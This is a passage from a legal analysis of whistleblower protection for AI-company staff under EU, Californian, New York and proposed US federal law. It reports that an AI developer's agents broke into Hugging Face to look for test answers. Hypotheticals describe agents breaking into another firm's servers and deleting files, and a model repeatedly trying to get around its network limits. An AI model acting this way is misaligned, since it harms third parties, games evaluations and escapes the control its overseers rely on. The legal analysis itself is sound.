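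Other employees stay and leak information. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Business Insider obtained internal xAI documents about a project to train the company's chatbot, Grok, to recognise emotions. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations for the project. The staff who disclosed it anonymously were worried about how xAI might use their likenesses. In the EU, the Directive would have protected them if they had reported a suspected breach of data protection law to an authority. Because they went straight to the press, they would probably have had to rely on the journalist to keep their names secret.

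## August 2026: protection takes effect through national law

On 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act began to apply, and reports of breaches of the Act gained express protection.

Member states still control most of what happens after an employee reports. National law determines which authority receives her report, whether that authority accepts anonymous reports, which court hears her claim if the company dismisses her, how much compensation she can win and what penalty the company pays.

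### Late laws and an unfinished review

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Whistleblower Directive, and most missed the deadline. In March 2023 the Commission referred six of them to the EU's Court of Justice, according to JD Supra. The Court decided the Polish case in April 2024 and ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. It decided the other five cases on 6 March 2025:

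- Germany: €34 million
- Czechia: €2.3 million
- Hungary: €1.75 million
- Estonia: €500,000, plus €1,500 for each further day of delay
- Luxembourg: €375,000

The money goes to the EU budget, so people who lost their jobs in 2022 because their country had not yet passed a law received none of it.

Every member state had adopted a law by June 2024, according to European Sources Online. In a July 2024 report, the Commission criticised the content of these laws. JD Supra quotes the report as calling for improvements to the areas of law covered, the conditions for protection and the measures against retaliation, in particular the penalties and the exemptions from liability.

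Campaign groups judge the national laws more harshly. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), a network's online tracker, found in April 2026 that no member state fully complied with the Directive, and that the Commission had not yet taken action against any of them over the substance of their laws. Full compliance is a demanding standard, and the network wants stronger laws, but the Commission's own report supports the general point that national laws fall short. Also in April, Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) announced a study of all the national laws.

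The Commission also missed its deadline of 17 December 2025, set by Article 27 of Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to report on how the national laws work and whether the Directive should cover more areas. It opened its consultation in August 2025 and collected answers to a questionnaire from 28 January to 22 April 2026, after the report was due (Nowers and Terracol, *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, 2026). In June 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, described the evaluation as still under way (EESC 2026). In an opinion adopted that month, the committee warned that protection must work in practice and not only on paper (EESC news).

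The evaluation could lead the EU to add the AI Act to the Directive's annex, or to protect warnings about dangers even when no rule has been broken. Nowers and Terracol are wary of a revision, with some reason. Once legislators reopen the Directive, governments and companies can also ask them to weaken parts they dislike, such as the reversed burden of proof.

### How four countries cover breaches of the AI Act

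Germany, Ireland, France and the Netherlands all protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. Germany added the Act to its list of covered laws, while the other three have definitions broad enough to include it. An employee in any of the four can also report to the AI Office in Brussels.

| | Breach of the AI Act | Danger that breaks no rule | National authority for reports |
|---|---|---|---|
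| Germany | Separate entry in the whistleblower act since 29 July 2026 | Not covered as such | Federal Office of Justice |
| Ireland | Covered as a failure to comply with a legal obligation | Covered if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | Protected Disclosures Commissioner, or the regulator named for the subject |
| France | Covered as a breach of EU law | Covered as a threat to the general interest | Defender of Rights, or the authority named for the subject |
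| Netherlands | Covered as a breach of EU law within the Directive's scope | Covered in serious cases if improper conduct endangers public health or safety | House for Whistleblowers, or the competent regulator |

#### Germany

Germany's whistleblower act protects reports about a closed list of breaches. The older text, which the Red Cross branch DRK-Kreisverband Alfeld reproduces in *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, covers crimes, breaches in particular areas of law, and offences that carry a fine, but only if the rule broken protects life, health or workers' rights. A false summary of training material would have been hard to fit into any of these categories.

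The German parliament solved the problem in its law implementing the AI Act. One line of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) adds "breaches of provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689" to the list. The federal law gazette published the law on 28 July 2026, and it took effect the next day. Koivula and Koch had expected some member states to lag behind the AI Act, but Germany's law took effect four days early, although the country had paid the largest fine for transposing the Directive late.

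Most of the implementing law concerns AI systems rather than models, but the new entry in the whistleblower act applies to both. It therefore covers an engineer in Munich who reports that her company falsified a model's safety evaluation, even though no German authority can act on the report.

The engineer does need to choose the right office. The implementing law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, a central complaints office for breaches of the AI Act. It takes complaints from anyone and forwards them to the responsible authority. The whistleblower act has its own reporting offices, chiefly the one at the Federal Office of Justice, and protection under the act depends on reporting through the channels it recognises. If the engineer used the Bundesnetzagentur's general complaint procedure and then lost her job, her employer could argue that she had never made a whistleblower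 report.

#### Ireland

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Irish parliament, lists four Acts that the bill would amend. The Protected Disclosures Act 2014, Ireland's whistleblower law, is not one of them.

This probably does no harm. The Protected Disclosures Act covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, except one under the worker's own contract. Lynch and Davis explain that the AI Act's obligations are already part of Irish law because the AI Act is a regulation, so a company that breaks them fails to comply with a legal obligation. The Irish Act also covers likely danger to any individual's health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule.

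It is less clear who in Ireland should receive a report about AI. Irish ministers name "prescribed persons", mostly heads of regulators, to take reports in their own fields. These fields can be as specific as the development of the greyhound industry, whose entry was updated by an order of May 2025, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Whistleblowing Law Amended*. But Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, found no prescribed person for AI. The obvious candidate is the AI Office of Ireland, a new body that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) describes as central to the country's approach.

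If the list has no suitable entry, an employee can go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who looks for a body able to deal with the report and handles it himself only as a last resort. Koivula and Koch add that his office has a procedure for people to find out whether their disclosure would qualify before they report.

#### France and the Netherlands

France has the broadest definition of the four. Article 6 of the law known as Sapin II protects people who report a crime, a breach of EU or French law, or "a threat or harm to the general interest". A 2022 amendment removed the requirement that the threat be serious. The person must act in good faith and receive no direct payment for the report.

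A 2022 government decree names the French authorities that receive reports on each subject. Because the decree predates the AI Act, someone at an AI developer can most easily start with the Defender of Rights, an independent authority that redirects reports outside its own fields to the right body.

The Dutch Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 uses the Directive's scope to define which breaches of EU law it covers. Because Article 87 applies the Directive to the AI Act, a Dutch court should have little difficulty accepting that breaches of the AI Act are covered. The Dutch act also covers wrongdoing that affects the public interest, including danger to public health or to people's safety. However, the danger must result from improper conduct, and the matter must be serious, extensive or part of a pattern. A researcher who merely disagreed with a careful decision to release a model would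 probably not qualify.

The Directive's restriction to breaches of listed laws is less of an obstacle in Ireland, France and the Netherlands, which define reportable wrongdoing more broadly. Lawmakers did not write these definitions for AI, though, and a court might require more than a prediction about what a future model could do.

### Can an employee rely on Article 87 itself?

Suppose a member state's whistleblower law copies the Directive's annex word for word, and parliament has not added the AI Act to the list. An engineer there reports a breach of Article 55 in September 2026 and loses her job in October. That law does not cover her report, so she wants to rely on EU law directly.

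An employee of a private company such as OpenAI or Mistral cannot invoke the Directive itself against her employer. In *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a directive binds the member states and cannot by itself impose obligations on a private individual or company. It confirmed this in *Faccini Dori* (1994). An employee can invoke a sufficiently precise directive against the state as her employer, as Helen Marshall did against a British health authority, and a researcher at a public university could do the same.

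Article 87, however, is in a regulation, and private parties can rely on regulations against each other. In *Muñoz* (2002) the Court allowed a fruit trader to sue a competitor for breaking EU rules on grape labelling. The engineer would argue that Article 87 has made the Directive's rules part of the AI Act, and that they now bind her employer as the rest of the Act does.

The best authority for her is *Viamex* (2008), which concerned a regulation that subsidised exports of live cattle only if the exporter complied with a directive on animal welfare during transport. The Court accepted that a regulation can make a directive's provisions applicable by expressly referring to them, provided that the result respects general principles of law, in particular legal certainty. Article 87 contains an express reference, and "shall apply" is strong wording.

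Her employer would answer that applying the Directive to a new subject does not change whom it binds. The Directive requires member states to "take the necessary measures" to prohibit retaliation, rather than prohibiting companies from retaliating directly. On this reading, Article 87 obliges the national parliament to extend its whistleblower law to the AI Act, so the engineer's complaint is against the parliament.

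The employer could also cite *Monte Arcosu* (2001), in which a company relied on EU farming regulations that left an important definition to the member states. Italy had not adopted the definition for companies, and the Court held that the company could not derive rights from the regulations without it. The Whistleblower Directive also leaves a lot to national law, including the size of penalties and the form of compensation. *Viamex* is of limited help to the engineer because the exporters in that case were asking a customs office for public money and could be expected to know the conditions, whereas the engineer wants a court to impose on a private company a duty that national law does not mention.

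The employer's position seems stronger on penalties and compensation, because a judge would have to invent rules that the Directive leaves to parliaments. It is weaker on the ban on retaliation and the reversed burden of proof, which are precise enough for a judge to apply as they stand. A court could conceivably treat the dismissal as unlawful under Article 87 and then use ordinary employment law to decide what the engineer should receive.

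She has two other options if that argument fails. Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to interpret national law in line with a directive as far as possible. This would help if her country's law protected reports "within the scope of Directive 2019/1937", but a judge cannot rewrite an exhaustive list that plainly leaves the AI Act out. She could also sue the state for the loss its failure caused her, under a principle the Court established in *Francovich* (1991), but she would have to bring this second case after losing her job and probably her first case.

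There appear to be no court rulings on Article 87 yet, and no public retaliation claims under it. The article has applied for only a few months. Employment disputes take longer than that and often end in a confidential settlement, so the absence of cases does not show that employers have not retaliated.

### The Code's deadlines and the attack on Hugging Face

The Code of Practice sets precise time limits for the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act. Under Measure 9.3, as reproduced by Zacherl, a Signatory must send an initial report to the AI Office within the following times:

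| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

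These appear to be calendar days, since the Code uses the term "business days" elsewhere. The Code allows more time in exceptional circumstances. The Signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The time limit runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The duty also applies when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

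The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the starting date matters. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents broke in to look for test answers. METR, which investigated the attack for a report published in August, thought the aim was mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If that was the day OpenAI became aware, and if the Code applied to a model still in testing, the five days ended on 25 July.

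Outsiders can date an attack from the victim's records, but usually only employees know when a company first suspected its own model. If an engineer had found evidence in the logs on 14 July that her company's agents were responsible, and had told her manager, the five days would have ended on 19 July. Nothing public suggests that this happened at OpenAI, and Virkkunen has confirmed that the company reported to the Commission.

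An employee who wanted to report a missed deadline in July 2026 would still have been in the gap year, without express protection under Article 87. The three cases below are hypothetical and take place after the gap year ended.

### An engineer in Dublin

On 2 September 2026, the security team of an AI developer in Dublin discovers that the company's agents have broken into another firm's servers and deleted files. The developer has signed the Code and sells the model in question. Managers decide to keep quiet. An engineer on the team reports them.

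- **7 September:** The Code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach ends.
- **17 September:** The fifteen-day limit for serious harm to property ends.
- **21 September:** The engineer reports to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner and, through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, to the AI Office.
- **28 September:** The Commissioner's seven days to acknowledge the report end.
- **30 September:** The AI Office's seven working days to do the same end.
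- **9 October:** The AI Office should have told her whether it is competent.
- **28 December:** The national authority's three months for feedback end, counted from an acknowledgement on 28 September.
- **28 March 2027:** The national deadline ends if the authority has justified taking six months.

She is protected as an employee under the Protected Disclosures Act, and the Directive's provision on reports to EU bodies supports her report to the AI Office. The company may not dismiss her, demote her, threaten her or sue her for revealing what was necessary to expose the breach. Irish law does not protect reports of wrongdoing that it is the worker's own job to detect, which could worry a security engineer. But that exclusion does not apply where the employer itself is at fault, and here the wrongdoing is the managers' silence.

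If the company dismisses her, she normally has six months to take a claim to Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which handles employment disputes. The company must then justify the dismissal. She also has 21 days to ask a court to keep her employed or paid until the case ends. Compensation for unfair dismissal can reach five years' pay, which is generous by ordinary standards. But a fixed ceiling is hard to reconcile with the Directive's requirement of full compensation, and it may not cover the equity that an engineer at a successful AI developer would lose.

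#### Was the missed deadline a breach of law?

The company's best argument is that she reported a breach of the voluntary Code, which sets the five-day deadline, rather than a breach of the AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches and requires a result such as serious harm to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the agents had only looked around the other firm's servers, the company might have missed the Code's deadline without breaking the Act.

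She has good answers. The agents deleted files, which may amount to serious harm to property, and by 21 September even the longest of the Code's limits had passed. The Code bases its deadlines on Article 55, and the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to comply with that article. Even if a court decided that the deleted files were too trivial to count as serious harm, she would have had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. Her position would be stronger if her report said that she suspects a breach of Article 55 and mentioned the Code's five-day limit only as evidence of undue delay.

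#### When can she go public?

If the national authority takes no appropriate action by 28 December, she can go to the press and keep her protection. If the authority has told her that the case is complex enough to justify six months, she should wait until 28 March. The Commissioner may also pass her report to another body. Only the AI Office can act on a model, so the report could end up with the same officials in Brussels who already have her first one. She should ask the Commissioner in writing whose deadline would then apply.

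She could go public sooner if the agents were still attacking other companies, since that would be an imminent danger to the public interest. Even then, she should leave out details that would help someone else repeat the attack, because the company could argue that publishing them was unnecessary.

### A researcher in San Francisco

A researcher at the same company's San Francisco office has seen the same logs. She has a US contract and has never worked in Europe. On 21 September she sends the AI Office the same report.

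The AI Office can use it in the same way, because the company must give the same explanation whether the report came from Dublin or San Francisco. AIWI points out that regulators often accept reports from abroad, and that people outside the United States received 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021.

But she almost certainly has no EU protection if the company dismisses her. EU law applies to her employer because the company sells a model in Europe, but the Whistleblower Directive works through the national law that governs an employee's work, and hers is Californian. The Directive has no express territorial limit, and its rule on reports to EU bodies does not exclude people abroad, but she would still need a national law that gives her a claim and a court that will hear it. Ireland's law protects workers in Ireland, and nothing suggests that its parliament meant to regulate dismissals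 in California.

The answer is less certain if her employer is a European company with an office in San Francisco. Under the Brussels I Regulation, she could sue the company in its home country. The court there would normally still apply Californian law, because the default under Rome I is the law of the place where an employee habitually works. She could try to show that her contract had a closer connection with the European country, for example because the head office hired her, paid her and directed her work from there. She could also argue that the court must apply its own country's whistleblower law as an overriding mandatory rule, one that a country considers so important that it applies whatever law governs the contract. Both arguments are possible, but neither is reliable enough for her to risk her job on it.

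Her main protection from Europe is the confidentiality of the AI Office's channel, since she cannot enforce the Code's non-retaliation example in court. She would need to bring any legal claim under US law. AIWI suggests that the SEC's whistleblower programme may protect her if the company materially misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure. She should speak to a lawyer before she contacts the AI Office.

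If her colleague in Dublin has access to the same logs, a safer choice is for the colleague to make the report under the protection of Irish law. The AI Office would still get the same information.

### A contractor in Paris

A freelance tester in Paris works for a developer that uses its newest model only to help its own researchers write code. The company has no plans to sell the model. In her tests, the model repeatedly tries to get around the limits on its network access. The company reads her report, thanks her and changes nothing. She thinks the model could escape, but she cannot name a rule that the company has broken.

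The Directive covers her as a contractor, but it probably does not cover what she wants to report. Even under the Commission's broad view of internal use, a coding assistant for the company's own researchers is probably not on the market, so the AI Act's duties for models would not apply to it.

Unlike the Directive, French law covers her if she reports a threat to the general interest. A model that may escape and attack other companies' computers is a plausible example, particularly after the summer of 2026. Her fee for testing the model should not disqualify her, because the company does not pay her to make the report. The company may not retaliate by ending her contract early, spreading damaging claims about her or having her blacklisted.

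No French court has yet decided how likely or how close a danger from an AI model must be. The company would call her fear speculative and produce experts who agree. Test logs showing the model probing the network would help her far more than a general argument about the dangers of advanced AI.

She should also be careful about where she reports. Sapin II allows external reports to EU bodies, but that provision refers to breaches within the Directive's scope. If she warns only the AI Office about a danger that breaks no rule, the company could say that she used the wrong channel. Reporting to the Defender of Rights avoids that objection, and she can send a copy to the AI Office. But it is not obvious which French authority could do anything about an unreleased model.

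Proving retaliation may be harder for her than for an employee. The company has to justify cancelling her contract two months early, but if it lets the contract run out without offering another, it can say that the project has finished, as often happens with freelance work. She would need evidence that something changed after her report, such as an earlier email promising to renew or a new tester doing the same work.

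A tester in Munich with the same contract and logs would have an even harder time, because Germany's whistleblower act protects only reports of breaches on its list. She would first have to find a rule on that list that the company had broken.

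## 2025–2026: US laws and bills compared with EU protection

EU law almost certainly does not protect the researcher in San Francisco, but California's SB 53 gives them some protection. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. No federal law yet protects people specifically for warning about AI, although a bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

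### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The statute gives its special protection only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

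Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

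The second option sets a high bar. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
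- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the San Francisco researcher works on incident response, so she is a covered employee. Her company's agents have broken into another firm's servers and deleted files, and managers are keeping quiet. The damage is probably far below $1 billion, so she would have to argue that the attack revealed a foreseeable risk of a much larger one. That argument is plausible but hard to judge from logs.

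She could more easily report a broken rule. SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company's framework promises to suspend any agent that escapes, and the company left these agents running, the company has broken the law. A European colleague who catches a Signatory breaking the Code of Practice still has to connect the breach to the AI Act.

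SB 53 also avoids the EU's difficulty with unreleased models, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development, storage and use. The researcher does not have to show that her company has placed anything on the market.

The statute does not list foreign regulators as recipients, so it would probably not protect an employee who reported only to the AI Office in Brussels. She would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General.

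#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously, and must give the person who reports monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. They must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. The Whistleblower Directive does not require companies to accept anonymous reports or to inform their boards, and it allows three months for feedback.

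Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent notices at work or in writing every year. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received. The AI Office has not committed to publishing similar information about reports made through its own tool.

In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction before the case ends. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the court must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The whistleblower chapter sets no amount of damages, so she has to claim them under other California laws.

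SB 53's fines are small compared with the EU's. A large developer that hides an incident or breaks its own framework faces at most $1 million per violation, and the provision on fines does not mention retaliation.

#### The late amendments

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The complaint about eligibility is correct, because the final text does not mention contractors and leaves out most engineers. For example, someone who maintains the training computers and happens to see a falsified safety test is not a covered employee, because managing such risks is not her job.

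SB 53 partly addresses this gap. It preserves section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, and expressly confirms that staff who are not covered employees can use it to report violations of SB 53. The engineer could therefore report the falsified test if it made the company's published safety claims misleading. But section 1102.5 protects only reports of broken rules, so neither provision would protect her if she warned about a danger that broke none. The 2024 signatories most wanted to protect warnings of that kind.

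### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has often passed whistleblower laws for one industry at a time. The existing laws are poorly suited to AI developers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, but a model can be dangerous even when no one has committed such fraud.

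The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley introduced with three Democrats and two fellow Republicans, would protect reports about three things:

- any breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
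- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The bill has no threshold for computing power or company size, so it would also cover a nurse whose hospital ignores a dangerous fault in its diagnostic AI.

#### What "substantial and specific danger" means

The phrase comes from the law for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied it for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In the best-known case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that accidents had increased on a parkway because too few officers were patrolling it. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Two years later, it found that her warning about the parkway qualified.

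An AI engineer would have a strong case under this test if her company planned to release an agent next week and she had logs showing that it regularly escapes its test environment. A general fear that AI will escape human control within ten years would probably fail, however serious the harm, because the danger is neither specific nor imminent.

Under the bill, an employee of an AI developer would have to point to both a danger and a failure to respond appropriately, whereas Chambers only had to point to a danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the second requirement unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They write for AIWI, which supports the bill, but they want Congress to delete this requirement because they think it imposes a double burden of proof and lets an employer defend itself with any response, however cosmetic.

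The double burden is lighter than they suggest, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct she reports is a violation. She would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. Requiring an inadequate response is a bigger problem for early reports. If an engineer discovers a danger and tells her manager the next day, the company has not yet failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect this first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm.

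An engineer could report a security weakness, such as poorly protected weights, without having to show that managers had ignored her. The model also need not be on the market, whereas Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to models that are.

#### Who could claim, and what they could win

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues warn that it would leave out researchers at independent testing organisations that examine a developer's models under an unpaid partnership. These researchers may discover that the developer published only its good results, but the developer doesn't employ them. The definition of who is covered also mattered under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary.

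A protected person could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. If her employer retaliated, she would complain to the Secretary of Labor. She could take the case to a jury in federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision after 180 days.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year time limit, but this applies to the court action. An employee must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and the bill's procedure for this complaint comes from an aviation law that allows only 90 days. An engineer who relied on the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose her claim.

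An employee who won under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. For someone on $400,000 a year who wins after 18 months, the double back pay alone would come to $1.2 million. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to mention equity explicitly in the bill, because courts disagree about equity that an employee has not yet earned. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation, since the bill contains no fines.

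No contract could waive these rights, including an agreement made before a dispute to settle it by private arbitration. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley's office presents the bill partly as a response to AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements. But a company could still ask people to sign a clause that it could not enforce. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban on discouraging reports, modelled on the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers invoked. SB 53 is already stricter than the bill on this point, because it prohibits a frontier developer from even entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report.

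### Progress in Congress up to December 2026

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee in May 2025. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, supported it, but it did not come to a vote. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons submitted nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

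In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500.

After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain and politically complicated, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described a separate push to add chip export restrictions to the bill. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December, and an amendment that senators have only submitted may not reach the final text.

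The whistleblower bill, like every unfinished bill, will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so little time remains to pass it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so its supporters have a good chance of reintroducing it, but they would have to restart the legislative process.

#### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft included its own whistleblower protections. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would also have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Obernolte also co-sponsors Grassley's whistleblower bill, so the two bills compete mainly in that Congress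 might pass one and drop the other.

The draft's most disputed provision would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into separate bills, with the safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office told Saxena that this bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena's summary of the duties it would impose on developers does not mention whistleblowers.

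If Congress displaced SB 53 before passing a whistleblower law, covered employees in California might lose their right to warn about catastrophic risks. Section 1102.5 would be more likely to survive because it is not a law about AI. The risk has fallen somewhat because Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues cite.

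### New York

Sayidali and colleagues single out New York because most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, in its current form since January 2022, protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. It does not require 50 victims or a failure to respond, and it also covers former employees and many independent contractors. An engineer in an AI company's New York office is therefore protected when warning about a much wider range of dangers than a colleague in San Francisco.

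Unlike the Directive, Section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. An employee who knows that her company has hidden an incident will then be able to report this as a breach of law, without having to show how dangerous the incident was.

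In 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, asked people inside AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, she cited cybersecurity, economic and wider safety risks. Until the RAISE Act applies, her office can use its general powers and the state's data security law, so it could act on a tip about poorly protected personal data. The office might have little power over a model that is dangerous but legal, even though section 740 would protect the person who reported it.

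### The three systems compared

| | EU, since 2 August 2026 | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of a listed EU law, including the AI Act | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breach of SB 53 | Breach of federal law connected with AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness |
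| Persons | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, plus helpers, colleagues and relatives | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Routes | Employer, national authority or AI Office | Attorney General, federal authority, superior or responsible colleague; anonymous internal channel at large developers | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, superior or responsible colleague |
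| Public disclosure | Protected under set conditions | Not protected | Not protected |
| Burden of proof | Worker shows a report and harm; employer must justify its action | Worker shows that the report contributed; employer must prove it would have acted anyway | As in California |
| Waivers | Void | Developer may not make contracts that prevent protected reports | Void, including advance arbitration clauses |
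| Remedies | Full compensation, interim relief and penalties, under national law | Injunctions and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Rewards | None | None | None |

The Directive covers by far the most people, probably including the outside tester whom the federal bill would miss.

European employees can also report to a specialised authority, the AI Office. The federal bill would protect people who report to a regulator or a member of Congress, but it does not make anyone responsible for examining their reports.

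The burden of proof at first favours European employees, because the Directive requires courts to presume retaliation, whereas an American employee would have to show that her report was a contributing factor. This is easier than it sounds, because close timing can be strong evidence, and the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that a whistleblower under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same test, need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report.

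The American rules require an employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the whistleblower even without the report. The EU Directive sets no standard of proof for the employer, so the American test would probably expose a pretext more reliably.

The American approach goes further than EU law in protecting employees who report dangers that break no rule. LawAI regards this as the most important feature of the federal bill. A researcher who thinks a company's filters against biological weapons are far too weak could describe the danger and explain why the company's response was inadequate, without needing grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55 or any other legal duty.

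### The four principles of 2024

#### No contracts against criticism

The open letter asked companies not to forbid criticism over risks, or to punish it by withholding money that staff had already earned. None of the three systems goes that far. All of them stop contracts from blocking protected reports, but general criticism of a company's lawful conduct is not a protected report.

The three texts also treat earned equity differently. The Directive clearly forbids a company from cancelling someone's shares because they reported a breach. The federal bill bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", and a court could well apply that ban to a company that shuts a former employee out of a share sale. SB 53 bans retaliation without defining it, and mentions equity only to exclude a fall in equity value from the definition of property damage.

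#### An anonymous process

The signatories wanted one process that reached the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity that staff could verify. California's law comes closest to this within the company, because reports made through the anonymous channel must reach the directors. But the statute requires only a "reasonable" process, which the company can run itself, and staff may be unable to check that their reports can't be traced to them. Only covered employees have a right to use the channel.

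The EU provides better for reporting outside the company, because the AI Office's anonymous tool is open to far more people. The federal bill would not create a reporting channel. Neither the EU nor the US has set up the independent organisation that the signatories had in mind.

#### Open criticism

The letter's third principle would have let current and former staff raise concerns about risks with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. The law has changed least on this point. SB 53 and the federal bill protect no public statements. The Directive protects a public statement only if it discloses a breach and meets one of the Directive's conditions. The employees who have publicly called for a ban on superintelligence depend mainly on their employers' tolerance.

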